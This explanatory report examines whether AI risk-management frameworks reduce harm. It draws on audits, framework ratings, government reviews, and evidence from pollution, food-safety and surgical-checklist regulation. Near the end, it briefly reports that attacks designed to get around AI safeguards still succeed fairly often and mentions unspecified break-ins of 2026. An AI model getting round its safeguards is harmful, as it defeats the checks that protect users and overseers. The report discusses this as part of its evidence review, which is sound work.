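The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

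Several of the 17 may concern the same company, and some may not be breaches. Even so, the comparison shows that the city's low count reflects its reviews more than employers' conduct. The department was supposed to look for employers that had written procedures but didn't follow them, yet it didn't use its own formal workbook for judging possible violations. It also didn't consult the city's technology office.

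The department mostly waited for complaints, which rarely reached it. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's 311 hotline, operators sent 75% of them to the wrong place. Many applicants also have no way of knowing that a program rejected them. The lack of complaints was therefore weak evidence that employers were complying.

Enforcement may now be improving. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including handling complaints better and, where appropriate, asking employers to demonstrate their tools. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) expects more aggressive enforcement from him, with a larger budget and a new data analysis division, and advises companies to list the hiring software they use. New York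 City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

### What AI developers promised and what they disclosed

Unlike New York's employers, who must obey a law, the developers of the most capable models began with voluntary promises, and researchers have graded them in two very different ways.

Sixteen companies made eight commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, including testing their models for dangerous abilities and protecting unreleased model weights from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions. A company scored a point on a question only if documents it had itself published by the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes.

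The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and Apple, which had joined only in July 2024, scored lowest with 13%. On six of the eight commitments, at least one company got full marks. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

This study scores what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. A zero for security may mean that a company has no programme for catching insiders who steal its models, or that it has one but keeps it private to avoid helping thieves. Some of the 11 companies also build few models of their own, so they have less to protect. Nor does a good score show that the White House commitments changed a company's behaviour, because it may have been paying outsiders to find security flaws long before it made them. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report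 about six months after making such commitments, stating what they did and what they changed.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks. They assessed only the frameworks themselves, using 65 weighted criteria drawn largely from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm promise scored higher than a phrase such as "may consider". The researchers work or have worked at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management.

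Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best existing framework on every criterion.

| Area | Example of what the raters looked for | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | A process for discovering new kinds of risk | 16% | 47% |
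| Analysing risks | A stated risk tolerance | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | Safeguards specified in advance | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | A senior executive responsible for risk | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | | 18% | 54% |

Stelling and colleagues argue that companies could triple the median score just by copying each other's best provisions. But the gap between the median and this ceiling partly reflects how the ceiling combines the best scores from different companies. If one company scored 80% on testing and 0% on governance, and another did the reverse, both would average 40% and the ceiling would be 80%, even though neither had shown that a company can do both at once. The argument is most convincing for governance, because other industries have appointed risk officers and internal auditors for decades, and doing so requires no scientific breakthrough. Yet the median score for having a senior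 risk executive was 0%.

Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. This supports the complaint that developers describe acceptable risk in words like "severe" without giving a measurable condition. The low overall scores are harder to interpret because the benchmark comes from much older industries and the researchers call it aspirational.

The ratings have other limits. They measure whether a framework contains a provision, not how good the provision is, so a company can earn credit for a capability threshold set far too high. Scoring also takes judgement, although several researchers checked every score and published the reasons for it. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third. The researchers also scored a version of Anthropic's policy that still contained the promise to pause, which the company dropped in February 2026.

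OpenAI's scores of 83% in one study and 33% in the other are compatible because the studies applied different standards. The first measured whether a company had shown at all that it met the White House commitments, which were fairly easy to meet. SaferAI assessed whether a company's document promises what a nuclear operator would have to promise. Neither method could have detected a fault like the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers, because both rely on what companies write about themselves.

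Stelling and colleagues give one example of a company breaking a commitment. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but released its model Grok 4 without a model card, where developers usually publish them. Six other companies that had promised in Seoul to publish a framework had not done so.

The incentives have changed since these studies, because California can now penalise large developers that break their own frameworks. If frameworks score lower over the next few years, the reason could be weaker safety work or more cautious drafting by lawyers, and readers won't be able to tell which from the frameworks alone.

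### Government agencies

Governments ask companies to manage AI risks, and they have set similar rules for themselves. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. This is AI whose output is a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety, such as whether someone gets a government benefit. For each such system, a federal agency has to:

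- test it before use
- assess its likely impact
- monitor it once it is in use
- train the people who operate it
- arrange human oversight
- offer affected people a remedy or an appeal
- consult users and the public

Agencies had until April 2026 to do this or stop using the system. However, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase overall risk or get in the way of critical work. An agency could therefore waive human oversight for all ten of its systems and still comply with the memorandum, so the number of compliant agencies means little without the number of waivers.

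M-25-21 doesn't apply to national security systems, which include much military AI. The Department of Defense has its own Responsible AI programme, and the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed it for Congress in *Actions and Opportunities to Implement Responsible Use in DOD* (2026). In 2022 the department broke the programme into 64 pieces of work and divided them among its offices, military services and agencies. One of the first it finished was to name people to lead the rest. By February 2026 the department had counted 378 uses of AI.

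GAO found problems with staffing and with cooperation across the department. It recommended that the central AI office decide who does what in the forum for resolving Responsible AI issues, and how often that forum should meet. The programme was four years old and still lacked these basic arrangements. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on similar issues. One was to set a timeline for working out who belongs to the department's AI workforce, and GAO still listed it as open in September 2025.

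The findings make it doubtful that somebody with enough skill and authority is checking each of the 378 uses, though they don't show that any of them is unsafe. The pressure to move fast has grown, because a January 2026 strategy requires the department to become "AI first". The central AI office has also lost some standing. Since August 2025 its head has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of the deputy secretary.

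Agencies outside the military have also fallen short. In an earlier review of 23 federal agencies, GAO found that they had not met all the federal requirements on AI, and it made 35 recommendations.

New York agencies have had trouble working out which of their tools count as AI. According to *State audit warns of major gaps in oversight as AI spreads* (2025), the Comptroller examined four state agencies, including the prison service and the motor vehicle department. At each, auditors found missing or unclear policies, a lack of training and confusion over which tools the rules covered. City & State (2026) describes a separate audit that criticised New York City for relying on its agencies to report their own AI tools. Even a good framework will not lead an agency to assess the risks of a tool it has left off its list.

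### Why adoption can end in paper compliance

Many private companies say they use the NIST framework, and a widely repeated estimate is that 40 to 60% of the Fortune 500 have adopted it. This estimate is not useful evidence unless its source shows which companies answered and what the survey asked. One company might say it uses the framework because a lawyer has read it, and another because its head of risk can suspend an AI system.

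In *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, Simons and Broniatowski (2026) of George Washington University try to explain how a company can know a framework, produce all the right documents and still change nothing. They tested the NIST framework in a simulated lender, with a language model, GPT-5.5, playing four members of staff: a top executive, the head of one line of business, a middle manager and the employee responsible for the AI system.

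Each had to deal with two kinds of AI. One was a conventional model that gives loan applicants a risk score. The other was a "copilot", a chatbot-like assistant that helps underwriters as they work on a file. The staff faced three problems:

- a borderline refusal with a weak justification
- signs that the lender was treating a protected group worse, with no clear cause
- gradual changes in how people used the system, including relying on it too much

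The researchers ran each of the 24 combinations of four roles, two systems and three problems five times. A language model then scored the 120 responses.

In all 120 responses, the simulated employee understood the problem, could apply the framework to their own job and knew who was responsible for what. But only 57 responses had what the researchers call governance value, meaning the work helped the organisation notice a problem, make a decision or correct something. Only 22 described how the work would plausibly make harm less likely or less severe.

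| Simulated role | Responses with governance value, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Top executive | 30 |
| Executive in charge of a business line | 18 |
| Middle manager | 6 |
| Employee responsible for the system | 3 |

The people closest to a system are usually the first to see it go wrong, but only people who seldom see it working can stop it. Junior staff therefore wrote reports and set up controls that never reached anyone who could act on them. Simons and Broniatowski don't conclude that executives think better than junior staff.

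The type of AI mattered as well. Responses about the two systems scored about equally on governance value, but 17 of the 60 about the scoring model plausibly reduced risk, compared with five of the 60 about the copilot. A scoring model produces numbers, so the lender can set limits on them. A copilot might summarise a file accurately but put a gap in someone's employment in the first line, and underwriters who read only the summary would then refuse more people. A test of the summary's accuracy would not detect the problem. In the cases about changing use and overreliance, none of the 20 copilot responses plausibly reduced risk.

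Because AI played the staff and marked the answers, the test shows weak points in the framework but not how people behave. The method also produced some of the pattern, because only work that reached somebody with authority could get full marks, and the prompts gave that authority to executives. Simons and Broniatowski think real employees would do worse, since the simulated ones knew unusually well who could decide what. That is plausible, but real middle managers can also argue their case to an executive in person.

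The result fits the lender in the earlier example. Its hurried checkers surely knew they were rushing, but none of them could suspend the assistant. The head of risk learned of the problem only because the planted errors made it measurable. If the checkers had only written "time pressure" in a monthly report, the lender would have had a record of the problem but would probably have kept wrongly refusing people.

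Simons and Broniatowski point out that the easiest parts of a framework to adopt are also the most visible, such as meetings, dashboards and policies. The parts that change behaviour are harder to adopt because they involve limiting how people use a system, delaying a launch or giving someone the power to say no. A company under pressure can adopt the visible parts and postpone the others, and to outsiders it will look much the same as a company that does both.

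### What engineering disasters suggest

Older industries have had this problem for decades. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) compare AI development with well-known disasters. The title combines AUC, a common measure of a model's accuracy, with *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book about cars. The paper argues that accidents often look like freak events, but that people inside the organisation frequently knew of the danger.

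Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a few engineers repeatedly warned against launching in cold weather. NASA and its contractor had a process that let them object, but their objections didn't decide whether the launch went ahead. Kroll and colleagues conclude that an organisation has to agree beforehand to treat certain warnings as decisive, because permission to dissent isn't enough.

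The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 is an even closer match for paper compliance. The bank's risk staff ran a test which found that its bonds would lose a dangerous amount of value if interest rates rose. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model, much as the lender would be doing if it raised its tolerance after a bad month. About two and a half years later, rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, and its customers rushed to withdraw their money.

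Organisations can also use a human check to shift blame. After the self-driving Uber car's fatal crash in Arizona, prosecutors charged the safety driver, although the software had also failed. Kroll and colleagues use the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they could barely control. A loan checker with five minutes per file is in a similar position, since the lender's documents would show that a trained person had approved every wrongful refusal.

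They worry that because the NIST framework is so flexible, every organisation has to interpret it, and the search for risks can become an empty ritual that makes people feel safe. They also note that there is little research on whether the many proposed documents about AI models and data help anyone manage risk.

Case studies of disasters show convincingly how written procedures can fail, but not how often they do, because the studies start from failures. Many organisations rush and ignore bad news without ever having a disaster, and investigators rarely write about them. To find out how much a culture of haste raises the risk, researchers would have to compare organisations that have it with similar ones that don't.

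Kroll and colleagues also describe a practice that seems to work. Large internet companies give each service an "error budget". If a team promises that its service will run 99.9% of the time, the service may be down for about 43 minutes in 30 days. Once the team has used those minutes, the company expects it to delay new features, because releasing them might cause more failures. Managers can overrule this, but companies deliberately make doing so burdensome and require a written review afterwards.

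The error budget works largely because an internet company loses money when its service is down. The lender has the opposite incentive, since hurried checks save it money and the people wrongly refused bear most of the harm. Kroll and colleagues think that in such cases the commitment has to come from outside, for example from a regulator.

### What the documents are still good for

The paperwork still has value. The Comptroller's staff could find at least 17 potential problems in New York only because 32 companies had published their audits. Outsiders could see that xAI had broken a promise because the promise was in writing. Kroll and colleagues, who are sceptical of documents alone, accept that a failed test can become evidence for a whistleblower. They also value records that let investigators trace a failure to the decision that caused it. A court can use the same records to establish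 what a company knew and when.

But more documents don't necessarily mean more accountability. Kroll and colleagues warn that large amounts of irrelevant or incorrect paperwork can be worse than none, because they hide the few pages that matter. The New York reviews also show that publishing documents is not enough if the official who reads them misses most of the problems.

A document is most useful when it records results that others can check, such as those from the lender's planted-error tests, and not just that a procedure exists.

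## Do these frameworks reduce harm?

Nobody yet knows whether AI risk-management frameworks reduce harm, or by how much. Bengio and colleagues conclude that evidence on how well AI risk management works in practice "remains limited", partly because too few organisations report incidents or monitor their systems. As of December 2026, no study seems to have linked a whole framework to a measured fall in injuries, financial losses or wrongful decisions. The evidence is better for a few individual safeguards, and for similar rules in older industries, where some studies find clear benefits and others find none.

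### What studies of AI have measured

Bengio and colleagues consider it too early to tell how the latest legal requirements will affect risk management, let alone harm. An update to their previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), adds that current measures vary in effectiveness over time and between applications, so a measure that works for one chatbot this year may not work for another next year.

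*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) comes fairly close to testing whether monitoring helps. It used software to search reports of 480 incidents in the AI Incident Database for signs of practices that the AI Act, the NIST framework and EU data-protection law call for. Organisations had detected only 24 of the incidents through their own monitoring. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits revealed the other 456. The study rated the organisation as at least partly compliant with the AI Act's duty to monitor systems after release in 21 of the 24 incidents (87.5%), compared with about 24 of the 456 (5.3%).

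Much of that gap comes from the method. The software rated an organisation's monitoring of its system partly by who had detected the incident, so organisations that found their own incidents were bound to score better. The AI Act's monitoring duty for high-risk systems also had not yet taken effect, so a "non-compliant" rating mostly means that news reports didn't mention any monitoring.

A more basic problem is that every case in the study is an incident. If a hospital's monthly comparison catches a fault in its sepsis software before anyone is hurt, the case will probably never appear in the database. A study that includes only failures can't show whether monitoring prevents them, and the case studies of engineering disasters have the same limitation. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge this problem and don't claim to have shown cause and effect.

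The incident data suggest that many organisations could switch a system off but learned too late that they needed to. In 57.5% of the incidents, someone recalled, suspended or removed the system, but usually only after harm had occurred and outsiders had complained.

Other researchers estimate the effects of policies by simulation. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) uses language models to estimate how much various policies would reduce harm in scenarios written by members of the public. It then weighs those estimates against cost and public preferences. The results depend heavily on the weights. Equal weights favour a few cheap and popular policies, while putting more weight on harm favours many more. This could help a government decide what to try first, but the method predicts reductions in harm rather than measuring them.

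Medicine has a stronger tradition of testing whether things work, but it also has little evidence on frameworks. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched four databases for studies of medical AI after development. They found 1,214 records, but only 18 studies met their criteria. Trials of medical AI tools are becoming common, but they found that comparable trials of monitoring systems and governance arrangements remain "largely absent". *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, likewise found little mature evidence from systems in routine use.

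### Evidence for single safeguards

There is more evidence on clinical testing, in which a manufacturer checks a medical device on patients or their records before selling it. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical testing, after adjusting for company type, medical specialty and period of clearance.

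A later study of 903 devices, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker link. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. This raw comparison can mislead because devices that combine software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone. After adjusting for this and other differences, the researchers estimated that a typical device had a 4.9% chance of being recalled within a year without a clinical study and a 3.7% chance with one. The uncertainty ranges around both estimates were wide and overlapped heavily.

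Recalls are also a poor measure of harm. A careful manufacturer may recall a device over a minor fault, while a careless one may never notice a serious fault. Clinical testing probably helps, since it can reveal errors before a device is sold, but these studies can't show how many patients it protects.

Outside audits have improved some systems. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 35% of darker-skinned women but less than 1% of lighter-skinned men. In a follow-up, *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini found that the three audited companies had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by between 18 and 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered, had error rates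 of 31% and 23% for the same group. This suggests the audit sped up the improvement, although five companies are a small sample and the researchers measured errors on a set of photographs, not harm to people.

Evidence that a safeguard works doesn't show that a framework works, because the framework also has to lead organisations to adopt the safeguard. Suppose clinical testing halves the injuries from a device. If a framework persuades one manufacturer in five to test when it otherwise would not have, and the devices are equally risky, total injuries fall by 10%. If the framework only leads manufacturers to document tests they were already doing, injuries don't fall. A framework might also do more than any one safeguard, for example by helping a hospital discover that its nurses ignore a device's alerts. To measure a framework's effect, researchers have to compare organisations that use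 the whole framework with organisations that don't.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

Comparing organisations that use a framework with those that don't is a difficult way to tell whether it reduces harm, because careful organisations tend to adopt frameworks first. Suppose ten careful hospitals each have two serious injuries a year and ten careless ones each have six. If only the careful hospitals adopt a framework, and it has no effect, they will still have two-thirds fewer injuries than the others.

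Researchers can avoid this mistake by comparing each hospital with its own past, but serious harms are often so rare that random variation can hide an improvement or look like one. In the earlier example, checking every patient every four hours cut serious injuries from an average of five a year to two. A hospital that still averaged five would have two or fewer in about one year in eight by chance. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about seven hospitals with the checks and seven without to detect the improvement within a year, even if the hospitals were otherwise identical.

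Catastrophes are too rare for researchers to measure a framework's effect by counting them. If a framework halved a developer's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%, researchers would need about 4,700 years of data from developers with the framework, and as much from developers without it, to detect the difference. With six developers in each group, collecting that data would take almost 800 years. Researchers have to study safeguards and near-misses instead.

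A framework can also change how much harm an organisation records. Suppose a hospital improves both its care and its monitoring:

| | Late treatments that happened | Share recorded | Late treatments recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the framework | 20 | 25% | 5 |
| After the framework | 12 | 75% | 9 |

Late treatments have fallen by 40%, but the recorded number has risen by 80%. A manager who looked only at the records might cancel a programme that was working. To avoid this, the hospital could have outsiders review random samples of patient files from both years, using the same method. It could also track outcomes that staff record with or without a framework, such as deaths.

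Successful treatment can also make software look less accurate than it is. If an alert leads doctors to treat a patient early, the patient may never develop sepsis, so the alert looks like a false alarm. El Arab and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues showing that this feedback can make a working model appear to deteriorate, which could prompt staff to retrain it and make it worse.

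Finally, researchers often have no good comparison group. The AI Act will apply to similar systems throughout the EU at the same time, and companies may change their products elsewhere to match. Developers also replace their models every few months, so harm could fall because the new models are better. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that, with current data, evaluating a trend may take longer than the people who need the answer can wait.

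Researchers can learn much more when some places adopt a rule and similar places don't, as happened with toxic chemicals in the United States.

### Pollution-prevention plans

In the 1990s, 14 US states adopted laws that required manufacturing plants to review how they used toxic chemicals and to set their own goals and procedures for reducing the risks. These laws were management-based regulation, like Article 9 of the AI Act.

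Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used data on just over 31,000 plants to compare changes in states with and without these laws. Pollution was falling in many places anyway, so a simple comparison of before and after would have credited the laws with too much. The basic calculation subtracts the change in the other states:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{with law}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{without law}}$$

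Suppose average releases fell from 100 tonnes to 60 in states with a law and from 100 to 75 in the others. The law's estimated effect is a reduction of 15 tonnes, or 20% of the 75 tonnes expected without it. This assumes that releases would have followed the same trend in both groups without the law, which could be wrong if, for example, voters in the states that passed laws were already pressing companies to clean up.

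Bennear found that plants under the laws cut their releases more than other plants did. Other scholars summarising the study put the extra reduction at nearly 30% and report that it lasted about six years. The effect may have ended because the plants ran out of cheap improvements, or because the yearly plan became a routine that managers signed without reading.

Plants under the laws were also more likely to change their processes to produce less waste. This makes it more credible that the planning had an effect, because it shows how pollution could have fallen.

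The main weakness is that plants reported their own releases, and only if they used more than a set amount of a chemical. If that threshold is 10,000 pounds, a plant that cuts its use from 10,500 pounds to 9,900 and its releases from 2,000 pounds to 1,900 has reduced its releases by 5%, but its reported releases fall to zero. *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* (Stavins and Miller, 2004), a progress report on research that included Bennear's, describes an analysis of this problem in Massachusetts. Up to 40% of the state's reported decline may have come from plants dropping below the reporting thresholds.

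Plants in every state could drop below the reporting limits, so this possibility doesn't overturn Bennear's result. It would exaggerate the planning laws' effect only if plants under those laws dropped below the limits more often than others. That is possible, because a plant that has to study its chemical use will know exactly how close it is to the limit.

Bui and Kapon found a smaller effect from a broader group of state programmes in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* (2011). The programmes included free technical advice, seminars, grants, fees and penalties for not reporting. Bui and Kapon followed nearly 6,500 plants from 1988 to 2003 and estimated that the programmes cut average releases by 11 to 15% a year. To reduce the reporting problem, they studied only plants that had to report every year and chemicals whose limits had not changed. They also separated chemicals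 that other laws regulated, because the Clean Air Act alone covers about half of all reported releases by weight.

Technical advice reduced releases only for chemicals that the government did not already regulate strictly. Fees and penalties changed what plants reported only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. An earlier version of this research, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, found that increasing regulators' ability to monitor plants could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether the regulators could verify the figures. As in the hospital example, a higher figure may mean that plants have started reporting more honestly.

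Improvements also spread to plants in the same industry in other states, probably because companies learned from each other. Such spillovers make a programme look weaker than it is, since the comparison group benefits too. The same could happen with AI if many American hospitals adopted a European hospital's safety test.

Other studies of environmental programmes often contradict each other. Bui and Kapon cite four studies of a voluntary federal programme to cut 17 chemicals, of which two found a clear effect and two found none. *Flexible Environmental Regulation*, a later review by Bennear and Coglianese, concludes that flexible approaches "can sometimes work, to some degree", with results that vary as much as the policies. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private-Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese similarly warns that such approaches don't always change a company's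 performance much.

### Safer workplaces and safer food

OHSAS 18001 was a standard for managing health and safety at work. ISO replaced it with ISO 45001 in 2018. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, it relied on outside auditors to certify a company's procedures and did not set a maximum number of injuries.

Robson and colleagues (2007) reviewed research on this type of safety system in *The effectiveness of occupational health and safety management system interventions*. Most results were favourable, but the researchers judged the studies too few and too weak to support a recommendation for or against such systems.

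*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) used better data, from US government injury records. It found that workplaces seeking OHSAS 18001 certification were already safer than others, so some of the difference came from who chose to adopt it. But after certification, injuries and illnesses fell by about a further 20% compared with similar uncertified workplaces. This is encouraging for voluntary certification, although companies that choose to be certified may work harder at safety than those required to by a law or a customer.

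Food companies use a method called hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). A company works out where contamination could occur, chooses the steps at which to control it, sets a measurable limit for each step, such as a minimum cooking temperature, and records whether those limits are met. If it misses a limit, it has to correct the problem and decide what to do with the affected food.

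The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) began requiring HACCP plans in large meat and poultry plants in 1998. In the first year, inspectors found salmonella on about 11% of the chickens they tested in those plants, compared with 20% in an earlier national survey. But the USDA had also introduced limits on salmonella and begun testing for it, so the plans may not have caused the whole drop.

The improvement didn't last, and by 2005 the share of chickens testing positive for salmonella was back above 16%. Weaker enforcement may have contributed to the rise, because a federal appeals court ruled in 2001 that the USDA could not close a plant just for exceeding the salmonella limit. However, the yearly figures are only a rough guide to national trends because of how inspectors chose which plants to test.

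The FDA's HACCP rule for fruit juice is a clearer success. It requires producers to treat juice so that the number of dangerous germs falls by a factor of 100,000. *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule* (Minor and Parrett, 2017) estimated that the rule prevented several hundred illnesses a year. Producers had to achieve this reduction as well as write a plan, and they knew that heating the juice would achieve it.

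### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization (WHO) surgical checklist is much simpler than an AI risk-management framework. At three points in an operation, the team stops to check 19 items, such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and whether any sponges are missing. Two large studies of the checklist had very different results.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes and colleagues, 2009) describes the introduction of a checklist in eight hospitals around the world. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) examines what happened when hospitals across the province adopted checklists.

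| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101 |
| Operations before | 3,733 | 109,341 |
| Operations after | 3,955 | 106,370 |
| Patients who died | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Patients with complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |

The death rate fell by almost half in the eight hospitals, but in Ontario the fall, equivalent to about 64 fewer deaths in three months, was so small that chance could explain it. The checklists may still have had some effect there, because the Ontario results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 20% to a slight rise. Those results do rule out a fall as large as the one in the eight hospitals.

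One explanation is that hospitals complied only on paper. Ontario required hospitals to publish how often they used the checklist, and they reported using it in nearly every operation. But nobody independently watched whether surgeons stopped and talked to their teams or a nurse just ticked the boxes. Lucian Leape, a physician known for work on patient safety, argued in *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014) that the checklist probably failed because teams weren't really using it, and that hospitals need much longer than a few months to change how surgical teams work.

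The 2009 study may have exaggerated the benefit. It had no comparison hospitals, the staff knew that researchers were watching them, and the hospitals received training and local support. Other improvements made at the same time could have saved some of the patients. Ontario's hospitals also started with a death rate less than half that of the hospitals in the 2009 study, which left less room for improvement.

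In *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (2015), Haugen and colleagues introduced the checklist to surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals in random order, using the specialties still waiting for it as a comparison. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% of operations. Deaths also fell, but that drop could have been due to chance. The checklist therefore probably prevents complications when teams use it properly, but Ontario's experience suggests that ordering hospitals to use it is not enough.

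AI frameworks could easily follow the same pattern. An early study might find large benefits at a few enthusiastic hospitals with dedicated teams, and lawmakers might then require every hospital to adopt the framework and see little change. Researchers who evaluate such a requirement should observe whether staff follow the framework as well as count the harms, so that they can tell whether the framework itself is bad or staff aren't following it.

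### When such procedures work, and whether AI fits

In a model reported by Stavins and Miller, management-based rules are more likely to be cheaper than other rules for the same reduction in risk when firms differ widely, the risk is hard to measure, a traditional rule would require the regulator to know a great deal, and the size of the risk is uncertain. Lazer's research summary, *Regulation*, also lists varied sites and high measurement costs. AI fits all of these conditions well.

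When a risk is hard to measure, it is also hard to tell whether a rule has reduced it. Some of the reasons for choosing this kind of rule for AI are therefore also reasons to expect weak evidence about its results. Evidence from older fields suggests that planning rules achieve the most when people can measure the harm, the technology changes slowly, inspectors can check what firms do, and firms know a remedy that works. These conditions are a reasonable guess based on a handful of studies.

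People can measure some AI harms fairly well. A lender can have underwriters recheck old decisions to count wrongful refusals, and a hospital can count late treatments, but often nobody tries. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* argues that the FDA's main route to market lets a manufacturer sell a device by showing that it is similar to an existing one, without showing that it helps patients. Other harms, such as a chatbot slowly persuading people of falsehoods, are much harder to count.

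AI usually changes faster than juice production does. A pasteurisation temperature that killed germs last year will kill them this year, but a supplier can replace the pharmacy's model overnight. Even unchanged software can perform worse as patients, equipment and staff change. *Validation is not enough*, a long-term study of medical AI, recommends treating a successful test before release as "conditional and time-bound evidence" of safety. However, El Arab and colleagues report that one tool for deciding which patients need blood cultures performed steadily when researchers monitored it in real time. A planning rule can cope with change if it makes firms retest often enough, but frequent testing adds to its cost.

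Inspectors could check some AI systems well, but they often lack the right methods. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to undergo independent audits. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Srba, 2026) found that auditors used inconsistent approaches and lacked advanced methods for assessing complex algorithms. The paper proposes testing a platform's behaviour directly by creating simulated users and recording what the platform shows them. An inspector could test the lender's system in a similar way by submitting made-up loan applications.

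The availability of known remedies varies most. If hurried checkers miss wrongful refusals, the lender can give them more time and test them again. If sepsis software misses older patients, its developer can often retrain it on better data. But nobody has a dependable way to make a highly capable AI agent safe, as the break-ins of 2026 showed. Bengio and colleagues report that attacks designed to get around safeguards still succeed fairly often, though less often than before. They also find that computer scientists cannot yet provide robust, quantified assurance that a system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour.

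The lender's assistant and the sepsis software therefore meet most of these conditions, provided someone pays for the measuring and inspecting, but the most capable models meet few of them. A developer can still use a framework to restrict access to a model or delay its release, because neither step requires understanding exactly how the model might fail. But success with chemicals, juice or surgery is weak evidence that planning alone will prevent an AI catastrophe.

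### What the frameworks cost

Little is known about what AI frameworks cost in practice. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated in advance that building a quality management system for the AI Act from scratch would cost a company €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,400 a year for maintenance. At the top of that range, the total over five years is €687,000. A company with 20 high-risk systems could spread this over all of them, at about €34,000 each, while a start-up with one product would have to recover the whole amount from that product.

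Advance estimates of a rule's cost can be badly wrong. USDA economists expected the meat and poultry rule to cost $1.1 to $1.3 billion over 20 years. A later USDA survey found that from 1996 to 2000 the industry spent about $380 million a year complying with the rule, plus a total of $570 million on long-term investments, or almost $2.5 billion in five years. Companies also spent $360 million on food safety measures that the rule didn't require, so regulation was not the only reason they invested.

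The estimated benefits were even less certain, ranging from $1.9 billion to $171.8 billion over 20 years, depending largely on how many illnesses the rule would prevent and how the economists valued a life. The USDA at least had data on how many people salmonella makes ill, while no government has comparable data for most uses of AI.

The largest cost for a deployer may be staff time. If the hospital's four-hourly checks take $600,000 of nurses' time a year and prevent three serious injuries, the hospital spends $200,000 per injury prevented. If they prevent only one, it spends $600,000 on that one, and might protect more patients by hiring another doctor for the night shift. For a developer, the main cost may be computing power, as with OpenAI's monitoring, or lost sales while it delays a model.
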